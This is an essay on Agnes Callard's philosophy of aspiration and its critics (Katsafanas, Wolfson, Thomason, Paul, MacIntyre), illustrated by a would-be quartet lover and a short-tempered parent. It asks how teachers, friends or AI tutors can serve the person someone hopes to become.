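# Aspiration and AI: serving the self a person is trying to become

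## What it means to aspire to a value

Aspiration, as the philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word, is deliberate work over time to acquire a value that one so far grasps only in part. Callard presented the idea in her 2018 book, *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming*, and philosophers have since argued about how well it describes the ways people change. The idea also matters to anyone who tries to help an aspirant, the person doing this work, whether as a teacher, a friend or an AI system built to tutor or coach. The help that suits an aspirant's wishes today can differ from the help that suits the person she hopes to become.

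Suppose a listener who has never cared for chamber music wants to come to love string quartets. She was once bored at a concert but could see that the friend beside her was hearing something she wasn't. Now she listens to a quartet most evenings. When she is tired one night and asks for some music, whoever chooses it has to decide between songs she already enjoys and a slow movement she has twice abandoned. Or suppose a short-tempered parent wants to become patient. One morning, while one child still has no shoes on, he asks how to get everyone out of the door at once. A helper could suggest a threat that works, or could try to serve the patience he talked about earlier. To serve that patience, the helper would need some idea of what it would look like in him.

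### Valuing

Most people believe that opera, public transportation and early childhood education are valuable, but few value all three. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) adapts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which valuing something has four components. The person believes it is good, is emotionally sensitive to it, tends to see it as giving her reasons to act, and experiences all of this as warranted. Callard's mother values opera, so an expensive trip to Bayreuth makes sense for her. Callard merely believes that opera is valuable, so the same trip would mystify her friends. The fourth component excludes someone who keeps being drawn to something he thinks badly of and wishes he did not care about.

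These components also shape one another. Someone who values a painting understands why it is good partly through the pleasure she takes in its composition. A listener who has read that quartets are great, and separately finds them soothing while she cooks, has a belief and a pleasure but does not yet value quartets. Valuing also shows in attention and habit, such as whether she notices what the second violin is doing and whether she plays quartets without being reminded. The parent already believes that patience is good, but he still sees a child's slowness as an obstruction, where a patient parent might see someone learning to tie a lace.

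### Callard's definition

Katsafanas's (2019) *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* quotes the book's definition of aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. Aspiration is distinctive in that the value is new to the person, she only partly grasps it, and she pursues it for its own sake.

Callard's essay gives the example of Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He does not expect music to relieve stress at work or make him seem sophisticated, and the effort takes time and money from his existing projects. He could say he is pursuing music for its intrinsic value, but this would sound unconvincing because he does not yet appreciate that value.

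The change also has to be the aspirant's own doing. Here Callard follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person is active when she responds to what she takes to be reasons. This does not require a moment of decision. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason, 2019) cites a passage of the book about people who find that they have for some time been aspiring to be more loving and less spiteful in a relationship. Similarly, the parent may have been holding back sharp remarks for a year by the time he says aloud that he wants to be patient.

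The book's main example is two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without coming to understand the value of music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any way of raising it that didn't bring her closer to appreciating music. She cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class. She also has to motivate herself in ways a music lover would not: she forces herself to listen to symphonies, promises herself chocolate if she keeps going a little longer, and daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates what she hears. She acts on what Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, calls a proleptic reason, which is based partly on who she is now and partly on a value she expects to grasp only later.

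Jane can bribe herself with chocolate and still be aspiring, because she uses it to keep her attention on the music. A bribe that kept her in her seat while she read her phone would not help her, though it might suit Brad well.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds Jane implausible. Wolfson argues that Jane, as described, takes almost no pleasure in music and mostly reproaches herself for failing to appreciate it, so stamp collecting or snail-racing would do just as well if she thought it worthy. Someone who really aspires to love music has already felt some pull. Perhaps a piece both baffled and intrigued her, or a critic plainly heard more in a performance than she did. This correction is fair, and it is compatible with the definition, since grasping a value in part means grasping some of it. Callard's account of starting her classics doctorate fits the correction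 better than Jane does. She could see enough good in the life of a classicist to want to learn more, but could have said little beyond that she wanted a fulfilling life. The quartet listener fits too, since she felt some pull during her evening beside the friend.

Even an aspirant who feels really drawn to a value may not know whether she is making progress. Thomason describes someone trying to like yoga who cannot tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends cannot tell either, and they have reason to doubt her, because people feel pressure to have approved aspirations, such as wanting kale and never wanting donuts. For the same reason, a listening history full of quartets would not show whether the listener has come to value them.

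### Other ways of changing

Ambition is the pursuit of an end whose worth one already grasps, such as money or status. If the listener wanted to learn about quartets so that she could hold her own at dinners with her firm's senior partners, she might work as hard as Bill and need as much teaching, but she would know what the work was for. Callard, quoted by Wolfson, writes that an ambitious person may not know how to clear a hurdle but still knows why she wants to clear it. One person can have both motives, as Jane does with her grade.

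In self-cultivation, a person changes her habits, skills or desires to serve values she already has. Callard, then a vegetarian, kept refusing the meat her relatives in Hungary cooked for her. She came to see the refusals as a failure of hospitality, which she valued, so she set out to eat meat and then to like it, since a good guest enjoys what she is offered. Her appetites changed a good deal, but she valued hospitality throughout and so knew in advance what she would gain.

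The short-tempered parent could be either a self-cultivator or an aspirant. One of Callard's self-cultivators is a woman who habitually insults her in-laws and sets out to stop. A parent is in her position if he wants to stop shouting because he already cares, fully and steadily, about his children feeling safe. His outbursts are akrasia, or acting against his own better judgment. He is an aspirant if he suspects that unhurried time with a slow child has a value he does not yet see, though many real parents will have both thoughts.

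A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has one, and he may satisfy it by taking a drug that dulls the craving. A review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine uses such a drug to distinguish acting on oneself from aspiring. The smoker takes the drug for the sake of something he already wants, whereas a music student comes to want music by listening to it. Aspirants often have second-order desires too. Wolfson discusses two of Callard's characters, Satisfied Sue and Aspiring Anne, who enjoy music to exactly the same degree, but only Sue is content with that. A general wish for new preferences would not amount to Anne's aspiration, however. Callard points out that such a wish would be as good a reason for emigrating as for having a child.

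The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways of entering a new life: opting, converting and drifting. In *Opting* (1985), she reserves the word "opting" for a choice that a person knows will transform her beliefs and desires and that she cannot take back. Afterward, the person judges her life against the option she rejected. A likely example is King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. Converting changes a person just as deeply, but the convert feels compelled, with no real alternative, and comes to see the old life as wrong. St. Paul is the classic example. A person who drifts makes a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one, and ends up locked into a marriage or a career.

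Aspiration differs from each of these because it takes continued effort toward a target. The listener does not choose to love quartets on any one evening, and she can stop whenever she likes. She has to keep herself at it, unlike St. Paul, and she knows what she is working toward, unlike a drifter. Ullmann-Margalit describes a strategy that looks like aspiration from outside. A person may break a big choice into small, reversible steps to get a foretaste of the life on offer, for instance by living with someone before deciding whether to marry. By contrast, Callard says that in her classics years she had set herself the task of coming to like the career, rather than trying it out as one tries a new flavor of ice cream.

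### The argument from liberal education

A skeptic can dismiss examples like Bill by saying that he was cultivating himself if he loved music enough at the outset to be guided by it, and that the change merely happened to him if he did not. In her essay, Callard responds with the case of an undergraduate studying the liberal arts, which she thinks fits neither description.

Callard describes a parental model of education, in which teachers and administrators understand what the education is good for and the student does not have to. She accepts this for young children but finds it disrespectful to adults. In the consumer model, the student already knows what she wants and is satisfied when her education matches it. But a student goes to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, so she could not have specified it beforehand. Callard concludes that learning what is good for her is the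 student's own work, done with help. A helper could make the consumer model's mistake with the quartet listener by playing whatever she picks, or the parental model's mistake by choosing for her.

Callard argues by elimination, though some students do fit the consumer model, since they want a credential and get one. She does not claim to know how often college lives up to her description. She needs only that the description make sense, and the essay is convincing on that point. But Thomason suspects that philosophers, who tend to be reflective and intentional about their own lives, overestimate how much of human change takes this form.

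The undergraduate is also hard to fit under the definition, because she often has no particular value in view. Bill is pursuing music, and if he switched to classics and then to romance, Callard would call him a drifter. She would say that a person trying to "find herself" with no idea where to look is flailing. Yet Callard moved from physics to classics as an undergraduate without feeling that she had broken off her education. She explains that a university holds the project together from outside. It offers nearly any subject a student might come to want, expects no expertise at the start, and puts her among people who will guide her in a field if she devotes herself to it.

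### Hard cases

Someone might join a gym to protect his health and hope to come to love exercise. Wolfson reports that Callard's book does not count this as aspiration, because the new love would serve a value he already has. He may still end up loving exercise for itself. Katsafanas once detested running, but he liked being outdoors and having a clear head. He set out to learn to enjoy running and eventually came to love it for itself. By the third mark, such a project changes from self-cultivation to aspiration once the runner pursues running for its own sake, which may not happen on any particular day.

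Whether a medical student is aspiring also depends on her motive. A student who enrolls for a secure career is not aspiring, even if she leaves with new values. On Callard's view, a student is aspiring if she has only a schematic idea of doctoring and wants to discover its worth. Wolfson replies that most applicants have already cared for a sick friend or bandaged a sibling, and that they want to help people, with no thought of acquiring a value. That seems right for a student whose compassion is already formed, because she is learning new ways to act on a value she already has.

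Callard counts acquiring a taste for wine as aspiration. A drinker who has been struck by one glass, and wants to taste in it what others taste, shows all three marks of aspiration on a small scale. Wolfson's social climber, who learns to talk about wine to rise socially, is ambitious rather than aspiring, though both may accept the same teacher's corrections. Wolfson also imagines a diner who tries liver and onions because she already likes trying new dishes. She does not know what she will find, but she is acting on a value she already has, so not knowing what one will get is not enough for aspiration.

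A child of musicians may grow up loving quartets without setting out to. Her love is as real as anyone's, but she did not aspire to it, because her parents did the work of cultivating it. Adults can also change without setting out to. Thomason describes a person who gets up early to exercise because no other hour is free, and is surprised to find after a while that she has become a morning person and likes it. There is no sharp line between upbringing and aspiration, since Callard allows that an aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it.

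Callard adds a condition that is harder to accept: people can aspire only to something good. On her view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, because he has nothing to discover beyond power and wealth. Thomason worries that this moralizes the idea too much. As a counterexample, he offers the band Motörhead, whose singer, Lemmy Kilmister, said in 1975 that it would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. A band could work at that for years and gradually understand it better. The dispute matters in practice because a helper who adopted Callard's condition would have to judge whether a goal was worthwhile before treating anyone as an aspirant.

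### One person under two descriptions

The present self is the person as she is now, with her tastes, habits and wishes, including the wish to change. The aspirational self is the person she hopes to become, who would fully hold the value she now pursues. Both terms describe one person, though they can suggest two people with rival claims and a helper who judges between them.

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it, and asks on whose behalf anyone could judge whether he chose rightly. But she also prefers the term "personality identity" to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "personal identity", and her term fits this case because the man's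 personality changed a great deal while he remained the same man.

The listener is one person too. The self who loves quartets as she hopes to doesn't exist yet, so a helper can't ask that self for instructions. The helper has only her own description of that self, as someone who would hear what her friend heard, and she may revise it as she listens. Her present self also includes more than Thursday's tiredness, because she still wants to love quartets when she asks for the songs she knows.

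## Whether it is rational to pursue a value one does not yet hold

The quartet listener gives up an hour most evenings to music that she does not yet much enjoy. She is sincere about it, but philosophers have found it hard to say what reason she has for doing it. The difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. A person acts rationally only if she acts on a reason she has, and she has a reason only if she grasps what makes it a reason.
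2. The reason for working to love quartets is the value of quartets.
3. An aspirant does not yet grasp that value.
4. So an aspirant lacks the reason that would make her effort rational.

If the listener did grasp the value, she would have the reason, but she would no longer need to make the effort. In Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Callard said it seems to follow that nobody should ever try to take up a new interest, since they would have a reason to try only if they already had the interest. The problem resembles one in Plato's *Meno*, which she also discussed. Meno argues that a person cannot inquire into what he does not know, because he would not know how to start, and has no need to inquire into what he does know. Socrates answers with a story about knowledge from before birth. He will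 not vouch for the story, but he insists that people will be better and braver if they inquire.

The listener's friend cannot remove the difficulty by explaining what is good about quartets, because the listener still has to hear the music. Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues in *Beyond Words* that people can fully appreciate many values only through direct experience, and that a report of someone else's reasons cannot replace it.

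Few aspirants start with nothing, however. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Hartman (2019) describes Gina, a college student deciding whether to take a music appreciation class. Glimpses of the value of classical music have left her discontented with what motivates her now, but she does not know what she hopes to gain. Much of the dispute is about how much reason such glimpses give an aspirant to act. Wolfson thinks they give her all the reason she needs, and Katsafanas thinks she has plenty of other reasons as well. Callard argues that she can act now on a reason she will fully grasp only later. L. A. Paul accepts something close to the argument's conclusion for the largest changes in life, at least when people choose them by imagining how they will turn out.

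### Choosing to be changed

Paul treats a large personal change as a choice about whether to undergo an experience. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that they teach a person something she could not have learned without them (Villiger 2024, *Transformative Experience*). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit. Someone who has never tried it may hear that it smells like dead rats, or that people either love it or despise it, but she will not know what it tastes like or whether she will like it. Other experiences are personally transformative, meaning that they change a person's core preferences or values. Falling in love does both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. That entry finds earlier versions of Paul's idea in David Lewis's work on what experience teaches and in Ullmann-Margalit's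 work on big decisions.

Such experiences cause trouble for the standard theory of rational choice. On that theory, a person multiplies the value to her of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul objects that a person cannot assign a value to an outcome when she has no idea what living through it would be like. Her present preferences may also be a poor guide, because the experience may replace them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul applies the argument to parenthood. She concludes that neither choosing to have a child nor choosing to remain childless is rational if the choice depends on projections of what having a child would be like. In her 2014 book, she suggests that people can instead choose for the sake of discovering who they will become.

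Callard thinks this approach gives too much importance to the moment of choice. The review in The Philosophers' Magazine points out that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both assume deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change runs its course. Callard replies that people become parents gradually. In Thomason's summary, would-be parents imagine the life, try to learn about it, and spend time with children while asking themselves what being a parent would be like. They may at some point say "let's go for it", but that moment comes partway through a long process of learning, before the change is complete.

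The listener's case fits this objection because she only has to decide whether to play one more quartet. She would be in the position Paul describes if she had to decide tonight whether to be a lover of quartets for life. Playing one more takes perhaps half an hour, and if she hears a little more in it than she did last week, she will have something new to go on when she decides about the next one. The short-tempered parent can proceed the same way, by trying to be unhurried for one morning and seeing what he notices.

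The idea of gradually learning a value fits having a first child less well. Wolfson agrees that babysitting and talking to parents give a person some idea of the life ahead, but these are easier to walk away from than a child is. Many parents also say that meeting their newborn changed them at once, which does not sound like gradual learning. So Paul's framing may still be better for changes that are sudden and hard to undo.

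Even for the listener, gradual learning explains how she could come to grasp the value of quartets, but not why she should take a step that her present tastes do not recommend. Callard accepts this. She distinguishes facts about where a person is headed from facts about where the person is now, and holds that an aspirant's reasons have to include both. An aspirant tries to decide as she would if she could wait until she knew the value fully.

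### Reasons with two faces

Callard proposes that aspirants act on proleptic reasons, each of which has two faces. The distal face is the value the person hopes to grasp later, and the proximate face is whatever already appeals to her. In Conversations with Tyler, Callard said that a student who cites the greatness of classical music as her reason will sound a little hollow, because she cannot say much more if someone asks. Her other motives, such as admiring some people in the class or fantasizing about a richer life with classical music in it, are easier to explain but more embarrassing. The student can see that these motives are not her whole reason.

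Callard insists that the two faces belong to a single reason. A man who walks to the store for milk and for the exercise has two reasons, and either would make sense without the other. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, Callard argues that the music student's case is different. If she gave only the value of music as her reason, she would be claiming to love it more than she does, and if she gave only her grade, she would sound as if she cared about nothing else. If she had both as separate reasons, she would already be a music lover, and it would be strange for her to take a class in music appreciation. Callard concludes that the student's reason has two faces because she is in transition.

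The quartet listener's reason would be double in this sense. She likes a quiet hour after work, and she would enjoy being able to talk to her friend about the music. She also thinks there is something in the music that she is missing. On Callard's view, the quiet hour helps explain why she sits down to listen, but it counts as part of a proleptic reason only because she uses it to get at what she is missing.

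Callard also argues from the nature of desire that ordinary reasons are not enough. Suppose someone listens to music in order to desire it more. Callard says her existing desire cannot explain this, because a desire explains only attempts to satisfy it. Someone who is slightly thirsty has a reason to drink some water, but her thirst gives her no reason to make herself thirstier. Similarly, a slight desire for quartets might lead the listener to listen to ten minutes of one and then stop, satisfied.

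According to Wolfson, Callard argues that the listener's second-order desire to want quartets more also needs a ground, and that this ground is again the value of music. In the student's case, all of these desires depend on a valuation of music that is quite weak. If that is right, adding more desires about desires will not help.

### What follows for Williams's view of reasons

Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what she already cares about, a view called internalism about reasons. He illustrated it with Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family urges him to join the army because of the family's long military tradition. Owen hates everything about military life, and enlisting would serve nothing he cares about. On Williams's view, Owen's family is wrong to say that he has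 a reason to enlist, however admirable the tradition may be.

Callard concludes that proleptic reasons are not internal, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. Williams allowed deliberation to include imagination, so an internalist could suggest that the music student comes to see the value of music by imagining it. Callard replies that the student's imagination cannot reach so far beyond her present concerns, since she would not need the class if it could.

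Wolfson thinks that internalists can easily accept this. People usually appeal to external reasons, meaning reasons that do not depend on what a person cares about, to criticize someone who fails to act. Owen's family does this when it tells him what he ought to do. But an aspirant is already doing what her supposed external reason recommends, and on Callard's own account she does it because of her proximate motives. The distal face of her reason then seems to explain nothing. Aspiring Anne enjoys music exactly as much as Satisfied Sue but is dissatisfied because she wants to appreciate it more. She has that dissatisfaction now, so an internalist can tell the two women apart without mentioning a value that neither of them grasps.

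The example of the quartet listener mostly supports Wolfson. She wants to hear what her friend heard, and it takes little imagination to see that listening to a quartet could help. She does not yet have a quartet lover's reason to listen, but she does not need it to start. Internalism is harder to defend on an evening when her desire has almost disappeared. If her reason depends on what she cares about, it may weaken just when she most needs it, whereas Callard can say that the value of quartets still gives her a reason to continue. An internalist would have to reply that people still care about things when they do not feel that they care, as a worn-out parent still cares about his children at the end of a bad day. That seems true of the listener too, provided that her desire comes back.

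### Many ordinary reasons

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration raises any special puzzle. He grants that a desire on its own does not explain why someone would deepen it. But he sees no point in considering desires in isolation, because people almost never act on just one. Someone eating a salad may want salad, or something crunchy and healthy, and there is no agreed way to count these desires.

Katsafanas's own history with running shows how a person's other desires can give them enough reason to pursue a value they do not yet hold. He reports that at first he wanted to stop at every moment of every run, though the challenge appealed to him. As he grew fitter, running became less unpleasant, so he had less reason to stop. He also began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as the sense of control from sticking to a course of action despite pain. At each stage he had enough reason to run,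 and by the end he had far more than at the start. He sees no need to add a reason that depends on what he would value once he became a runner.

The listener's reasons could build up in a similar way. In the first month she listens because the house is quiet and she is curious about what her friend heard. By the third month she recognizes a theme when the cello takes it over, and she looks forward to that. Her listening makes sense each evening, given what she cares about at the time.

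The two cases differ, though. Running gave Katsafanas fresh air and a clear head from the first day, whether or not he ever came to love it. The listener could get her quiet hour from any gentle music, so it does not explain why she chooses a slow movement she has twice abandoned over something easier. To explain that, Katsafanas has to mention her curiosity about this music in particular. He is entitled to do so, but her curiosity already involves some sense that the music is worth knowing.

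He also objects to the idea of a reason with two faces. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he also wants to win. He could get difficulty alone by filling his socks with rocks, or victory alone by playing against children. The two wishes combine into one reason, to seek opponents who are hard but possible to beat, and nobody thinks this reason calls for a new theory. Katsafanas makes a similar point about masochists, who want both pain and pleasure. These examples show that reasons can combine without simply adding up. But the athlete understands both things he wants, while the listener has only a dim idea of one of hers, so the comparison settles the matter only if there is nothing unusual about her dim idea.

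Katsafanas argues that people often act for reasons they understand only in part. A man arguing with a friend about who was at fault may not see the old jealousy driving him, but he is still arguing intentionally. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a person acts intentionally if she can give some account of what she is doing and why, and Katsafanas adds that the account need not be very deep. A music student can say that music seems valuable to her and that she is trying to understand why, or she can point to people she respects who value it.

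One might still object that the man in the argument does not know what he is missing, whereas an aspirant, as Callard describes her, knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. The difference is real and explains why the listener repeats a movement instead of waiting for her tastes to change. But it also supports Katsafanas's account, because knowing that she is missing something and wanting to find out what it is gives the listener a good reason now. His account fits her well once it includes that reason.

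It would fit some other aspirants less well. Katsafanas notices that all of Callard's examples are conventional, meaning that the aspirant can learn from people who already have the value. The first people to love a new kind of music have nobody to point to, as the listener has her friend, and would have to rely much more on what they hear for themselves.

### A partial grasp and a real pull

According to Wolfson, the mistake is the claim that an aspirant does not grasp the value. Callard says repeatedly that aspirants partly grasp it, but Wolfson argues that whenever she explains their reasons, she replaces this partial grasp with a proleptic reason. An aspirant has a partial grasp now, whereas a proleptic reason is more like an empty space that the aspirant will fill in later. Wolfson compares Callard's picture to an electric light that someone is switching rapidly on and off, when it should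 show a gradual dawn.

Wolfson thinks Plato offers a better model. In the *Symposium*, Socrates recalls a woman named Diotima teaching him that lovers of wisdom fall between wisdom and ignorance. The gods do not seek wisdom because they already have it, and the completely ignorant do not want it, so only people in between seek it. This directly answers the puzzle, which rests on the assumption that a person either grasps a value or does not.

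It also gives desire a larger role than Callard does. Wolfson borrows an example from the classicist Myles Burnyeat's work on Aristotle. Anyone can pick up the information that skiing is enjoyable, but a person learns it in the full sense only by skiing and coming to enjoy it. On this view, the pleasure is part of how she learns. Wolfson thinks Callard's music student has to bribe herself because she has only the information.

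Callard and Wolfson disagree most clearly about Alcibiades, the ambitious young Athenian in the *Symposium*. He says that Socrates makes him ashamed of his life, but that he goes back to his old ways as soon as they part. Callard thinks he aspires but fails because he does not try hard enough. Wolfson doubts that he is aspiring at all, since he wants Socrates and shows little interest in philosophy. For example, when Socrates proposes that they think things through together, Alcibiades complains that they did not have sex. If Wolfson is right, telling Alcibiades to try harder or making him more ashamed would not have helped.

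Wolfson's version of the music student can readily say that something in the music appeals to her, that she has been curious since she heard a certain piece, or that other people seem to be getting more out of it than she is. These are the reasons of someone who is still learning, and they are good enough to act on. When her enthusiasm fades, she reminds herself what drew her to the class. She may still promise herself a treat for finishing her homework, but the treat could not replace an interest she had lost entirely. She may also find that she isn't very interested in music after all, and stop.

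Even a student who takes no pleasure in music may have an ordinary but unflattering reason for taking the class. She feels guilty about not appreciating something she believes is good, and the guilt is strong even if her interest is weak. Wolfson has pursued projects for this sort of reason and has sometimes realized halfway through that they held no interest. Wolfson would not mind much if such projects turned out to be irrational. A person can begin something for poor reasons and develop good ones once a real desire has grown.

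Wolfson's account fits the quartet listener better than Callard's. The listener's curiosity about what her friend heard is a reason she has now. A stranger telling her that quartets are great would not be enough, because she has heard the same about many things she has never pursued.

Wolfson may go too far about attention. Callard writes that aspirants have to be more self-oriented than they should be, because part of a would-be music lover's attention goes to whether she is letting herself get distracted. Wolfson finds this completely false to the experience of becoming interested in something, and points out that it would be an odd way to make a friend. The listener will hear less if she spends the slow movement asking whether she is enjoying it yet. But she may sometimes need to notice that she has been thinking about work for five minutes, and this thought about herself brings her back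 to the music.

Callard's emphasis on what an aspirant does not know also has some merit. The listener might suppose that her friend heard a kind of calm, and discover a year later that it was closer to a quarrel among four players. In that case her early reason was partly mistaken, though she was right to keep listening. Callard allows for this when she says that a person can act rationally on a conception of the good that she knows is "not quite on target". Wolfson can allow for it too, because the hope of getting more than she can foresee may be one of the listener's reasons from the beginning. That hope and a partial grasp of the value together seem enough to make her effort rational. The idea of a proleptic reason remains useful as a description of how she holds her reasons provisionally and expects to replace them with better ones.

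Callard has returned to these questions since the book came out. Callard (2025) lists on her curriculum vitae a "Response to Critics" from March 2021, in a symposium on the book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, which also published Katsafanas's review. Wolfson complains that the book barely engages with Aristotle, who held that people learn what is good partly by practicing it. In 2022 Callard published a paper on Aristotle's theory of habituation. Her 2020 paper on Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend* has "Transformative Activities" in its title, which suits her view that people change through what they do over time. In 2023 she wrote a *New York Times* essay titled "I Teach the Humanities, and I Still Don't Know What Their Value Is". If even a professor's grasp of a value is incomplete, the difference between an aspirant and the person she hopes to become is one of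 degree, much as Wolfson thinks.

Callard's interviews seem to conflict on how well aspirants understand themselves. In Conversations with Tyler, she said that people cannot aspire to something without knowing that they aspire to it. But when Miller's Book Review, in *Philosophy Not Working for You?*, asked her to illustrate aspiration with her own work on it, she said that at first she had not known she was working on it. She had written a dissertation on weakness of will, and only after other philosophers refuted it did she realize that her topic had been aspiration all along. The two remarks are compatible if an aspirant needs to know only roughly what she is after, which is all that Wolfson's account requires.

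### What a helper can rely on

Katsafanas's account suggests that a helper who wants to keep the listener going should start with the pleasures she already has. They could propose a quartet for a quiet supper or a concert with the friend, and let her reasons for listening accumulate. She will probably keep listening, and may well notice more as she does. But some of these pleasures don't depend on her hearing anything in the music. If quartets become background music for cooking, she will have more reasons to play them without being any closer to loving them.

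Wolfson's account gives a helper something more specific to look for, which is whatever has already caught the listener's interest. The helper might ask which passage at the concert made her friend lean forward, play it for her again, and then choose something slightly harder. Wolfson would prefer a teacher who builds comprehension in steps to the disciplinarian Callard imagines. A helper could likewise ask the parent about a morning when he did slow down, and what he saw while his child struggled with a lace. If he remembers that the child was pleased with herself, he has already grasped a little of what patience is for, and he can look for it again. If the parent or the listener can't find anything that draws them, the helper has some evidence that the project is not for that person, or at least not yet.

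Callard's account leaves the most room for trust in a value that the person will grasp only later. It would allow a helper to encourage the listener through weeks when she gets nothing from quartets, because their value does not depend on her mood. But Callard accepts a limit. In a passage Wolfson quotes, she says that once an aspiration has developed far enough, the right person may urge the aspirant to work harder or advise her to stop. Before that point, an aspiration is more like a hope and offers little to criticize.

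Such trust is risky because the listener cannot check what the helper promises. Callard acknowledges that aspirants make many mistakes. She and Cowen discussed Lila, a character in *My Brilliant Friend*, who marries Stefano partly in the hope of a better life, but he soon beats and rapes her. Callard agreed that Lila had been aspiring and that the marriage was a misstep. A helper who encouraged Lila to persevere would have given her terrible advice.

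It is safer to ask for trust in a method than in the value itself. Wolfson mentions the film *The Karate Kid*, in which a boy waxes his teacher's car without knowing what this has to do with karate. He takes the exercise on trust, but he knows he wants to learn karate. The listener could likewise accept advice to play the slow movement four more times without seeing why, as long as she still wants to hear what her friend heard. If she no longer wanted that, the helper would be asking her to trust that quartets are worth loving at all.

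## What teachers and partners can do for an aspirant

The quartet listener can tell that she is missing something, but she cannot easily tell whether an evening's listening has brought her any closer to it. If she likes a slow movement, she may be hearing what her friend hears or just enjoying a pretty tune. In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) treats this as the normal position of an aspirant. The aspirant is trying to improve the same judgment she would need to assess her progress, so she has to rely on the assessments of others.

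In *The Nature of the Virtues*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) gives an example similar to the listener's. He writes that if he took up music without accepting that he could not yet judge it correctly, he would never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets, let alone appreciate them. He thinks the same is true of every practice, which he defines as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. His examples include chess, farming and family life, so the short-tempered parent is learning a practice too. People can criticize a practice's standards, but a beginner has to start by accepting the best ones so far.

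Callard contrasts the aspirant with a medical patient. The patient doesn't know how to cure herself, but she knows she wants to be well, and she can always leave the medicine to her doctor. An aspirant can't be sure she even wants the value she is pursuing until she has it, and nobody else can grasp it for her. She therefore relies on people who already have the value, but less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.

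Wolfson replies that how much a learner needs other people depends on the activity, whether or not she is aspiring. A student of ancient Greek composition needs a tutor to mark her work, while one who only wants to translate Greek into her own language can teach herself. Wolfson also mentions Paul Pena, a blind blues singer who taught himself Tuvan throat singing and the Tuvan language. So some aspirants can manage without a teacher. The listener might manage with recordings and a good book, but she wants to hear what her friend heard, and she can hardly check that alone. The parent needs others even more, because his children know better than he does what his mornings are like for them.

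### What a helper supplies

An aspirant needs an example of someone who has the value. Crockett (2023), in *The Role of Positive and Negative Moral Comparisons in Aspirational Projects*, describes the philosopher Karen Stohr's account of what moral exemplars do. They help a person imagine living by other ideals and learn what she would have to change, and they can make her want to change it. Kant was skeptical because people like to feel superior, so they tend to compare themselves with someone worse or find fault with someone better. Stohr suggests choosing exemplars who are somewhat removed from one's own circumstances. It is easier to learn about courage from Martin Luther King Jr. than from a braver friend. By the same reasoning, the parent might learn more from a nursery teacher than from a brother whose calm already annoys him.

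Crockett adds that a person can also learn from bad examples if he looks for the same fault in himself and does not just enjoy feeling superior. If the parent hears a stranger snap at a toddler in a supermarket, he may recognize his own tone.

A helper can also set exercises. Callard writes that aspirants repeat the same thing until they get it right, "without knowing in advance what 'right' is." A good exercise gives them something definite to attend to. The friend might ask the listener to follow only the viola through one movement. A coach might ask the parent to count to ten before he speaks, or to describe afterward what his daughter was trying to do. Counting may stop a sharp remark, but the description gives him practice in noticing what a patient parent would notice.

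Aspirants also need correction, since they often can't see their own mistakes. Crockett cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's essay on jerks, people who culpably fail to appreciate others' perspectives. A jerk is unlikely to discover by introspection that he is one, so Schwitzgebel advises asking other people, "tell me, what am I like?" The parent may believe he was patient this morning because he never raised his voice, but his partner heard him sighing in the hall and can correct him.

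Finally, an aspirant may want someone to judge whether she should continue. MacIntyre holds that people without experience of a practice cannot judge the goods it offers, which limits whom she can ask. An acquaintance who has never cared for chamber music is not qualified to tell the listener that there is nothing more to hear. But a music teacher may be too fond of quartets, or too dependent on the fees, to advise her to stop. The listener could ask the teacher whether she is hearing more than she did in the spring, then decide for herself whether the hours are worth it.

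### The child who plays chess for candy

MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular desire to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and promises to make winning difficult but not impossible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is his only reason for playing, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find new reasons in the game itself, such as the analytical skill and strategic imagination it calls for, so that if he cheated he would defeat only himself.

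MacIntyre calls candy an external good of chess, like money and prestige for adults, because there are always other ways to get it. The internal goods of chess are available only through chess or a very similar game, and only people who have played can recognize them. An adult might resort to candy because he can't explain what is good about chess in terms that would mean much to a child who has never played.

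Whether the candy leads the child to value chess depends partly on what the adult rewards. He rewards real games at the right level of difficulty, so the best honest way to get more candy is to think harder about chess. If he rewarded time spent at the board, the child could get just as much candy while staring out of the window. If he always let the child win, the child would have little reason to think ahead.

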